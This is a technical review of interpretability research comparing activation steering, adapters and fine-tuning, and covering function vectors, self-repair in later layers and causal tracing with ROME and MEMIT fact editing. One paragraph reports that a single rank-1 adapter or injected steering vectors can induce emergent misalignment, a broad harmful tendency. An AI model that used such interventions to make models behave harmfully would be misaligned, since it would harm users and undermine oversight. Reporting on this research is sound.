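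In a Llama 3.2 model, Adila and colleagues found that the MLP's output was 40 to 70% as long as the block's output. This shows that an adapter after the MLP misses a large part of the stream. It doesn't support their inference that steering after the MLP covers at most 70% of the change from fine-tuning, because the length of the MLP's output doesn't limit the length of a vector added to it. The lengths also aren't shares of a whole. If the MLP's output is 70% as long as the block's output and at right angles to the rest of it, the rest is 71% as long as the block's output.

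An adapter after the block receives only the sum of the MLP's output and the rest of the residual stream, so it may be unable to separate them. Adila and colleagues prove that a linear adapter there can exactly copy a linear adapter after the MLP if the two parts of the sum lie in subspaces that share only the zero vector, because a projection can then separate them. In real models the subspaces usually overlap, so the copy is approximate.

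### How close adapters come to full fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues trained linear rank-8 adapters placed after the block on six benchmarks, including yes/no questions, school mathematics and nested list operations. They trained only 0.04% of the parameters, and in three models the adapters' average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. The table gives each method's average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

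| Model | One constant vector per layer | Rank-8 adapters | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

The adapters, which respond to the input, scored 2 to 4 points higher than the vectors, but they also have more parameters, which may explain some of the gain. Differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise, because the fine-tuning scores come from a single run. Some tasks show larger losses than the averages do. In Qwen3-4B, the adapters scored 3.1 points below fine-tuning on list operations.

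These adapters act at all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B and all 36 of Qwen3-4B, so the results don't show that an adapter at one layer can replace fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of the site from the effect of intervening at every layer.

The site alone does not explain the advantage over an earlier method called ReFT either. ReFT also changes the residual stream. In this comparison it did so at every layer with the same number of parameters, yet it fell 4.7 to 10.9 points short of fine-tuning in the same three models. ReFT acts only at selected prompt positions, which may account for part of the gap.

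### Functions that only one method can express

Adila and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning and steering can each express functions that the other cannot. The block's output is $x + W_2F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is the MLP's hidden vector and the function $F$ is held fixed. Fine-tuning $W_2$ reweights the features in $F(x)$ but does not change the $x$ term. A linear adapter after the block multiplies the whole sum, so it cannot treat $x$ and $F(x)$ differently when they lie along the same direction.

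Their example has a two-dimensional output. The original block maps a number $x$ to $(x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ 0)$. The two methods can change this to

$$\text{fine-tuning: } \big(x + \alpha_1\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \alpha_2\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big)$$

$$\text{steering: } \big(\beta_1(x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)),\ \beta_2(x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x))\big)$$

For the inputs 1 and −1, the first coordinate is originally 2 and −1, respectively. Fine-tuning cannot change the −1, because ReLU is zero there. Steering can change both values but must keep their ratio.

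| Desired first coordinate | At x = 1 | At x = −1 | Fine-tuning | Linear steering | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2x + 2 ReLU(x) | 4 | −2 | no | yes | yes |
| 2x | 2 | −2 | no | no | yes |

To get $2x$, fine-tuning removes the ReLU term and steering doubles what remains. (The general proof inverts the matrix $A - I$ where it needs to invert $A$, but this slip does not affect the conclusion.)

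The result depends heavily on $F$ being fixed. Full fine-tuning also changes $W_g$ and $W_u$, which changes the features. With two ReLU neurons, an MLP can compute the identity as $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and fine-tuning can then produce every function in the table. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their claim holds only if $F$ cannot represent the identity.

Normalization restores part of the difference between altering activations and altering weights. The MLP receives a normalized vector, so its input is almost the same for $x$ and $2x$, and an update to its weights adds almost the same vector to both. A linear adapter on the unnormalized stream adds twice as much to $2x$ as to $x$.

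The limit on steering applies only to linear adapters. In the example, positive inputs give positive sums and negative inputs give negative ones, so a nonlinear adapter could produce $x$ by halving the positive sums and leaving the negative ones unchanged. On Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references, nonlinear adapters did about as well as linear ones in Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more. Restricting adapters to linear functions may therefore have little effect on performance on such tasks.

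If the two methods complement each other, using both should improve results. Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and adapters together, forcing their outputs into perpendicular subspaces because otherwise both tended to learn the same directions. Across nine combinations of model and task, joint training beat the best single method in three, by at most 0.6 points, tied in two, and lost in four. The example proves that the simplified methods differ in what they can express, but these results give little evidence that the difference matters much in practice.

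### When constant vectors are enough

Meral and colleagues tested constant vectors on diffusion transformers, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. They took six image models that reinforcement learning had improved at tasks such as writing legible text or composing several objects. They froze the original models and trained vectors at the block outputs to imitate the improved models. The vectors varied with the block and the stage of generation, but not with the prompt, and recovered 90.0 to 96.3% of the improvement.

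How much of the gain the vectors recovered depended heavily on how the researchers obtained them. For text rendering, the average difference between the two models' activations (a difference-of-means vector) recovered 21.5% of the gain, while the trained vectors recovered 94.4%. If a difference-of-means vector fails, that is therefore weak evidence that no constant vector would work.

A constant can have different effects on different prompts because attention responds to it differently. Suppose an image position gives a share $m$ of its attention to the text, and steering shifts every text key by the same vector $\delta$. With the image keys and the position's query $q$ fixed, the new share $m'$ satisfies

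$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\,e^{q^\top\delta/\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $d_h$ is the width of the attention head. If the exponential equals 3, a share of 20% rises to 43%, while a share of 2% rises only to 6%. The query also depends on the prompt, so the factor itself varies.

Constant vectors worked less well when supervised fine-tuning taught a model to draw unfamiliar subjects. For six fictional people, they recovered 68 to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more. In image models trained with reinforcement learning, a LoRA of equal size had no detectable advantage over constant vectors. Constant vectors may be enough to strengthen abilities the model already has, while learning new material benefits from changes that depend on the input.

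The recovery is less complete in a robot-control model. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that constant shifts at all sublayers recovered 50 to 89.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning on three benchmarks, using the best shift strength for each.

### Interventions at a single layer

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a constant vector at one layer, and repeated this for each layer. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

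| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, sampling tokens | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Original model, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector at the best layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The best single vector achieved about 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning in Qwen and 88% in Llama, measured from the sampling baseline. Part of this gain comes from making the model less random. In Llama, always taking the most likely token closes two thirds of the gap without any training.

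Vectors at different layers can raise the score in different ways. Qwen's last-layer vector produced half of the full gain, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Appending "To" to the original model's prompts gave about three quarters of that vector's improvement. A single vector that scores about as well as fine-tuning therefore may not have reproduced everything fine-tuning changed.

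Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, convert LoRA updates directly into vectors. They multiply an update by a strength $s$, so that the model is unchanged at $s=0$ and has the full update at $s=1$. The vector is the average rate at which the state begins to move as $s$ increases from zero:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\partial h_\ell(x_j, s)}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=0}$$

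This has two sources of error. The state may follow a curve instead of a straight line as $s$ grows, and its initial direction may differ between the $M$ prompts. Kunda and colleagues bound both errors using second derivatives.

The tested writing styles were elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. The table gives the percentage of outputs that showed the requested style, averaged over single styles and combinations of styles.

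| Model | Weight updates at all layers | Vectors at all layers | Vector at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4 | 76.4 | 55.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 32.6 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 |

In Qwen, much of the loss comes from using only one layer. In Mistral and Gemma, adding layers does not eliminate the loss, so the problem is more likely the conversion into constants. Analogies had the largest drop, from 74.2% with weight updates to 20.2% with single-layer vectors. Since Kunda and colleagues computed these vectors without training them to produce the styles, better constants may exist.

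A small intervention may also be enough to cause emergent misalignment, a broad tendency toward harmful behavior that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adopts an earlier setup that induces it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead injects vectors taken from fine-tuned models into the activations. These vectors also produced the behavior, but they had almost no effect at layers 24 and 25 of Qwen3.5-27B. A vector trained for those layers might have worked.

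### Single attention heads and single dimensions

The exact site inside a block can matter for a vector that someone has already trained. Sinii and colleagues took the vector trained just before Qwen's final block and inserted it at other points in that block. When they skipped the attention step, it kept more than half of its gain, and giving it to the value projection of one attention head closed the gap. (The value projection computes the information that attention mixes between positions.)

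Moving a vector within the block lowered performance, but training a new one at the new site recovered it. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so shifting every value by the same amount shifts the head's output by that amount, whatever the weights are. A suitable constant added after attention should therefore have the same effect, and a vector trained there scored 38.8, compared with 36.9 for the original. In Llama, no single head closed the gap, but a vector trained after attention again matched the original.

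Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, intervene on single dimensions, the individual numbers within an activation. Their method multiplies a chosen number $x_i$ by $1+\gamma_i$ before a weight matrix uses it. Since

$$Wx = \sum_i x_i\,W_{:,i}$$

this is exactly the same as multiplying column $i$ of the matrix by $1+\gamma_i$. Here the equivalence between activation and weight changes holds at any size, not just to first order.

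In one test, Feng and colleagues steered a 128-dimensional attention head in Llama 2 7B Chat on a set of yes/no questions. Accuracy was 70.52% without steering, 73.70% when an existing method steered the whole head, and 74.53% when only one dimension was steered. Steering four helpful dimensions raised accuracy further, but adding two harmful ones reduced it.

Steering the whole head can reach everything that steering one of its dimensions can, because the other 127 dimensions can be left unchanged. The comparison therefore shows that the whole-head method used a poor direction, not that the site is more limited. The winning dimension was also the best of 32 tried, so its lead of less than one point may be partly luck.

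Scaling at most 100 selected dimensions of the MLPs in Gemma-2-9B gave an average accuracy of 83.96% on five reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, compared with 82.05% for the best earlier method and 78.21% without steering. Choosing the dimensions at random gave 79.08%, and adding fixed amounts to the selected dimensions instead of scaling them gave 82.05%. The gain therefore came both from the choice of dimensions and from scaling, which makes the size of the change depend on the input.

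## Whether later layers use, ignore or undo a change

A change to the residual stream affects the output only through the later blocks and the final unembedding. If the blocks that would act on the new content have already run, it can remain in the stream with almost no effect. The same vector can therefore work at one depth and fail at another. This is consistent with Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem, which allows a different vector for every layer. Most experiments, by contrast, insert content taken from elsewhere, which the remaining blocks must turn into an answer.

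### Questions that combine two facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs the facts that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examined how six models handle such two-hop questions. The models belong to the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families and have 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

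They built 82,020 questions from the Wikidata database. To exclude lucky guesses, they dropped any question the model still answered correctly after they removed either "Imagine" or "the performer of". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite answering both halves correctly on their own, where it has both facts but does not combine them.

Patchscopes is a method for finding out where each answer forms. It inserts the state recorded at one position and layer into a different prompt. That prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with "x", and the recorded state replaces the one for "x". If the model continues by writing about John Lennon, the recorded state must have identified him. The table shows the average layer at which Patchscopes first revealed each answer, for questions the model got right.

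| Model | Number of layers | "John Lennon", at the end of "Imagine" | "John Lennon", at the final position | "Yoko Ono", at the final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

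In every model, the second answer appears at the final position several layers after the first answer appears at the end of "Imagine". The order within the final position is less clear. In three of the models, "Yoko Ono" is readable there earlier on average than "John Lennon". (The averages come from different sets of questions, because the method does not find every answer in every case.)

Attention has to carry the first answer from "Imagine" to the final position. Biran and colleagues looked for this transfer in three ways, including blocking attention between the two positions for seven layers at a time. At least one method detected it in 78 to 97% of the correctly answered questions. It first showed up around layers 10 to 15 in the smaller models and layer 29 in the 80-layer one. A researcher who wants to replace John Lennon with another singer by editing the state above "Imagine" has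 to make the edit before this transfer.

### Copying a late state to an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues suspected that the model fails when the first answer appears too late, at layers that no longer hold the facts needed for the second step. They tested this with back-patching, in which they recorded the state at a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the recorded state at the same position in an earlier layer. The blocks in between then processed it a second time.

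Back-patching at the end of "Imagine" produced the right answer to 32% of the failed questions for Llama 2 13B and up to 66% for Pythia 6.9B. Back-patching at the final position did so for 36 to 62%.

In these figures, a question counts as solved if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, and identifying the pair that worked requires already knowing the answer. So 66% is an upper limit on what a rule for choosing the layers in advance could achieve. Some successes may also be accidental. If each pair had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the right answer by luck, a 32-layer model would appear to solve 39% of the questions. Real pairs are not independent, so this is not an estimate of how many successes were accidental, but a baseline, such as patching in states from unrelated questions, would make the success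 rates more convincing.

The pattern of successful pairs is better evidence. Inserting the state at a high layer never worked at the end of "Imagine", as expected if the model needs to do more computation after the patch. At the final position, most successes came from copying a state from an upper layer to a low one.

There is weaker evidence that models fail because the first answer appears too late. In Llama 3 8B, the first answer appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model answered incorrectly and at layer 8.9 when it answered correctly. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier when the model answered incorrectly.

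*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers another explanation for why back-patching works. On this account, shallow layers recall many possible answers and deeper layers select among them. Inserting a late-layer state at an early layer would make the shallow layers more likely to recall the right answer. The two accounts differ on the order of the steps, but in both, early layers must do something with the state that late layers do not.

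*Back Attention* (2025) builds a similar return path into the network. After an ordinary forward pass, a lower layer attends to the states of higher layers and can use their contents in its own computation. A one-layer transformer with this addition learned faster than one without it, though the added attention step's extra parameters may explain some of the difference.

When back-patching produces the right answer, some state at the last layer's final position would produce the same next token, because the reachable sets are nested. But a researcher who intervenes there needs a state that already contains the answer. At an early layer, they can insert a state that identifies only John Lennon, and the later blocks may retrieve his wife's name. Later interventions have to supply more of the result because they can make less use of the model's knowledge.

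### Vectors that carry a task

An inserted vector can also specify an operation. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then gives "big", a language model usually continues with "small". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted a vector from such prompts. Inserting this vector makes a model give opposites even when the prompt contains no examples.

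They first looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They ran the model on prompts with shuffled pairs, which give no usable pattern, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correct prompts. The heads that most increased the probability of the right answer form a set $\mathcal{A}$, which has ten members in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ on that task:

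$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and $j$ is the head. Todd and colleagues added this vector at the final position of prompts with no examples, about a third of the way through each model. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French. The test used only questions that the model could answer when the prompt included ten examples.

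| Model | Layer | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 15 of 44 | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vectors worked best at early and middle layers. Their effect fell sharply to almost nothing at late layers, most steeply in the largest models. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation in the middle layers instead of directly raising the scores of particular words.

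Two further arguments support this. First, no fixed shift can turn every word's vector into that of its opposite. The same shift would have to lead from "big" to "small" and back again, so it would have to be zero. The second argument uses substitute vectors built to favor the same output words as the function vector. A substitute that matched the top 100 words gave opposites 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original. Matching the whole vocabulary raised this to 39.6%, so the favored words account for part of the effect, at least for this task.

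The late drop shows that the vector needs later blocks, but it does not alone prove Todd and colleagues' inference that the computation is nonlinear. In the two-number model, every block is linear, yet the vector $(0,1)$ changes the first output number only if it is added before the last block. Part of the drop may also be due to the growing length of the stream, since they added the same vector at each layer.

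Todd and colleagues contrast their vectors with the word-vector shifts studied by Merullo and colleagues, which have the opposite pattern, working best at late layers and having little effect at early ones. A vector that specifies a task depends on later blocks to carry it out, whereas one that favors a particular word can act almost directly on the logits.

### An injected signal in Llama 3.1

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on depth in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They added a vector for a concept such as "origami" to the residual stream at one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence they had altered. The model has to compare positions to answer correctly, so a general change in its wording is not enough.

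With an injection at layer 2, the model chose correctly in up to 88% of trials, against 10% by chance. Accuracy reached 65% at layer 4 but was no better than chance from layer 11 onward. In another test, two sentences were altered by different amounts and the model was asked which change was stronger. Chance was 50% in this test, and accuracy reached 83% at layer 3 and averaged 47% at layers 15 to 30.

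To see how the model used the signal, Hahami and colleagues repeated the test with five sentences and an injection at layer 2. At layer 3, every attention head increased its attention most toward the altered sentence. But the right answer emerged slowly at the final position, where applying the unembedding matrix to the state gave the right sentence in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. An injection at layer 20 would leave only 11 blocks for this process, which seems to need more.

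They also found that the injected component shrinks as it passes through later layers, and suggest that this contributes to the failure of late injections. But an early injection passes through more layers and would shrink more, so shrinkage cannot explain why early injections work and late ones don't. The growing length of the stream is a more plausible contributing cause.

An early change can also affect an answer without giving the model any usable information. When Hahami and colleagues asked the model whether they had injected something, it appeared to detect strong injections at layer 0 with 97% accuracy. But the same injections raised the probability of "yes" by almost exactly as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. Intervening at layer 0 therefore has a large effect on the probability of "yes", but most of that effect is unrelated to the injected concept.

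### Later layers that compensate for a removal

Removing a component takes information away instead of adding it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one layer's output at a time in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model, and measured how later layers responded. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact and replaced each removed output with outputs from other prompts.

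A component's direct effect is what its output adds to a token's logit when every other component is held fixed. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes in later components. If an attention layer directly adds 1 to the right answer's logit, but later components add 0.7 more than usual when the layer is removed, the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues found about this much compensation in the middle layers, where later changes restored around 70% of the lost logit.

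Two responses helped compensate for the removed attention layer. In some cases another attention layer increased its contribution, which is called the Hydra effect. In others, late MLPs that normally lower the score of the most likely token lowered it less. The MLPs provided more of the compensation when the removed layer was closer to the output, and almost all of it when layer 23 was removed.

Other work calls both responses self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied it by removing single attention heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Self-repair occurred in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head that had supported the correct token sometimes raised that token's logit.

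Some of the repair needs no response from any attention head or MLP. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, and the final normalization then enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ is the normalization's divisor before the removal, $S'$ the divisor after it and $\Delta D$ the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

$$\Delta z = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

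when everything else stays the same. Suppose the logit $z$ is 10 and the head contributed 0.5 of it. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough figure, and it is probably too high, because they counted negative percentages as zero.

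A few neurons in the last MLP can account for much of the remaining compensation. In Llama 7B, this layer has 11,008 neurons, and the most active repairing neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the studied head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different prompts involve different neurons, so a researcher cannot avoid the compensation by switching off one fixed set.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies attention heads that take over when others are removed, using GPT-2 small and a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Three heads are mainly responsible for the model's performance on this task, and earlier research had identified eight backups. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone places a backup above an ordinary head 60% of the time, barely better than chance. Ranking them by how much their importance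 grows once the three main heads are removed raises this to 94%. A test that alters one component at a time can therefore miss components that matter for controlling the behavior.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured repair in GPT-2 XL after removing ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. The rest came from normalization and from heads that normally suppress copied words. Repair also occurred in Pythia-410M when the heads stayed active with their weights rounded to 4 bits, so repair does not require removing the heads completely.

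### Whether the compensation is already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components oppose a signal all along, rather than switching on when it goes missing, as the word "repair" suggests. In their view, removing the signal only removes the opposition. They tested this on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which had to judge statements as true or false.

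In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of only deleting this signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the neurons have their normal values, at 0 they no longer distinguish true from false, and at −1 they have the values from the opposite statement. The researchers then measured how much each later unit $r$ supported the correct verdict. A component that switches on after a loss should stay constant at first and then jump. One that always responds in proportion should follow a straight line:

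$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three strengths and used them to predict the results at two intermediate strengths, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a reliable slope $\gamma_r$. The slope was negative in 52 of these, meaning the unit opposed the signal, and positive in the other 16. They had chosen the units for their connection to words about truth and falsehood, so these proportions do not describe the models as a whole. The evidence also comes from a single task with a one-word answer.

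If compensation is a fixed response of this kind, it needs no separate treatment for small changes, because the Jacobians of the later blocks and the measured gain at the intervention layer already include it. Such compensation acts on additions as well as removals, so units that oppose a signal will partly cancel a steering vector that strengthens it. Intervening downstream of those units avoids the cancellation, but it also skips any computation in between that would have used the vector.

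### Layers that partly reverse the layer before

Layers often partly cancel each other's output even when nobody has altered the model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighboring layers add to the stream across about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, these vectors typically had a cosine similarity of −0.15 to −0.3, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern appeared mostly in the first two thirds of the layers and was absent in GPT-2 and Phi models.

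GPT-2 models lack this correction, so the self-repair found in them must have other causes. Nettasinghe and Joseph measured gain only in these models, so their gain curves may not apply to newer model families.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer responds to the one before it by scaling the earlier layer's contribution up or down before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition to the contribution grew almost in proportion to the contribution's size. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the direction of the removed contribution, which resembles self-repair.

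The correction is selective. If a change $\Delta$ enters a block and the block adds $\mu\Delta$ in response, $(1+\mu)\Delta$ remains in the stream. Among the strongest directions in the previous layer's contribution, Patrawala and colleagues found one group with $\mu$ near −1, which the next layer cancels, and another with $\mu$ near 0.5, which it strengthens. They suggest that a layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this.

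Cancelling a change along one direction does not necessarily cancel its effect on the output, because the block may also write the information along another direction. The values of $\mu$ come from a symmetrized Jacobian, which measures how much of the block's response lies along the original direction. In the two-number model, each block seems to apply a strong correction along $(0,1)$, yet the signal continues in the first number.

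Patrawala and colleagues propose that such corrections explain why steering often needs unusually large vectors. The correction starts to weaken once the previous layer's contribution is more than twice its normal size, so a large enough push could overcome it. Similarly, Ahmad and colleagues found that their straight lines level off when the inserted signal is stronger than a normal signal for the opposite answer. Neither group measured how strong steering must be to change a model's writing, so the connection remains a hypothesis.

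### Regions where small changes have little effect

Later layers can also damp a change that removes nothing and has no particular meaning, as they do inside the stable regions mentioned earlier. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* reports that moving from one prompt's state to another's typically crosses only one boundary between such regions, although hundreds or thousands of neurons switch on or off along the way. Prompts with different meanings tend to lie in different regions. This may help explain why patching in a complete state from another prompt can change the answer even when a short steering vector in the same direction does almost nothing.

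*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* tested newer models, including Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers rotated the state after layer 2 toward a chosen direction, without changing its length, and recorded the angle at which the state near the output began to change substantially. They took the median angle over 30 short prompts.

If later layers damp small changes as noise, they should damp meaningful ones too, unless they treat certain directions differently. A theoretical reason to expect this different treatment is that concepts must overlap slightly in a model that represents more of them than it has dimensions. The model would need to suppress the resulting interference without suppressing the concepts themselves.

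To look for special treatment, the researchers compared directions for single concepts, such as wealth or gender, with mixtures of two. They summarized the comparison in an exponent $p$. If each concept alone has an effect at angle $\alpha_0$, an equal mixture has the same effect at an angle $\alpha$ where

$$\sin\alpha = 2^{\,1/2-1/p}\,\sin\alpha_0$$

With $p=2$, the mixture works at the same angle as the single concepts. Across the six models tested, $p$ was about 2.3 for difference-of-means directions and about 2 for random ones. Concept directions therefore do behave differently from random ones, but only slightly. At $p=2.3$, the sine of the angle has to be only about 5% larger for a mixture than for a single concept. The choice of direction can matter far more. By one measure of the change in the output probabilities, the most responsive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as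 the least responsive.

These plateaus make weak interventions near the input less reliable. A stronger intervention can leave the plateau, and later blocks may then develop it into a coherent change, as they do with a function vector. Near the output, fewer blocks remain to either damp the intervention or develop it.

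## Where a fact is stored and where it can be changed

It seems natural to change a behavior at the place in the network that produces it. If layer 6 stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, a researcher who wants the model to answer "Paris" should presumably edit layer 6. Researchers often make the reverse inference too, taking a successful edit at layer 6 as evidence that layer 6 stored the fact. Single facts are convenient for testing both inferences because the right answer is short and easy to score.

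### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, proposed one method for finding a fact and another for changing it. The first, causal tracing, is a form of patching that runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model loses information about the subject.
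3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but puts back a saved activation at one layer and position. The rest of the computation continues as usual.

For this prompt, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. They define the tracing effect of an activation as the share of the lost probability that it restores:

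$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If putting back one activation raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, its tracing effect would be one half.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original state at layer 15 at the subject's last token ("le" in "Space Needle") recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring states near the output at the final position also had large effects, as expected, because those states feed directly into the prediction.

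The MLPs seemed to account for most of the effect at the subject. Restoring their outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues then restored a state while holding the MLPs at that position to their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer no longer helped, but restoring a higher layer helped almost as much as before. The effect of the low-layer states therefore depended on the middle-layer MLPs.

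Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs detect the subject and add facts about it to the stream, and that attention later copies these facts to the final position. They also conjectured that any of the middle-layer MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes only the second matrix, $W$, of a single MLP. They treat $W$ as a memory that receives a key, the vector $k$ that identifies the subject, and returns a value, a vector that carries facts about the subject. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

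First, they compute the Space Needle's key $k_*$ by running the model on 50 short random texts that end with "The Space Needle" and averaging the MLP's hidden vector at the last token.

The next step is to search for a new value $v_*$ by gradient descent. If the MLP outputs $v_*$ at that token, the model should answer "Paris", but its continuation of "The Space Needle is a" should change as little as possible.

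Finally, they replace $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$. If this number is a tenth as large for the Eiffel Tower's key as for the Space Needle's, the Eiffel Tower's value shifts by a tenth as much. ROME therefore adds a fixed vector with a strength that depends on the input, like a rank-1 LoRA update.

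In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more likely than the true one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of their paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded on every edited prompt, but afterward the true answer was more likely for only 40.4% of the similar subjects.

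Meng and colleagues repeated the edit at every layer and several token positions. The edit worked best at the subject's last token, and its effect on paraphrases peaked at layer 18, within the range of layers they had identified by tracing. They took this match as support for their account of where the model stores facts.

A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several MLPs and can insert many facts at once. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that it handles about 100 times as many edits as other approaches. For each layer, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) sets out, the update is

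$$\Delta = (M - WK)\,K^\top (C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ are the new keys and those of $M$ are the values they should return. The layers again come from causal tracing.

### Tracing results and edit success in GPT-J

In GPT-2 XL, the tracing and editing results agreed when averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether they also agree for individual facts. If so, when tracing points to layer 5 for one fact and layer 18 for another, edits at layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second.

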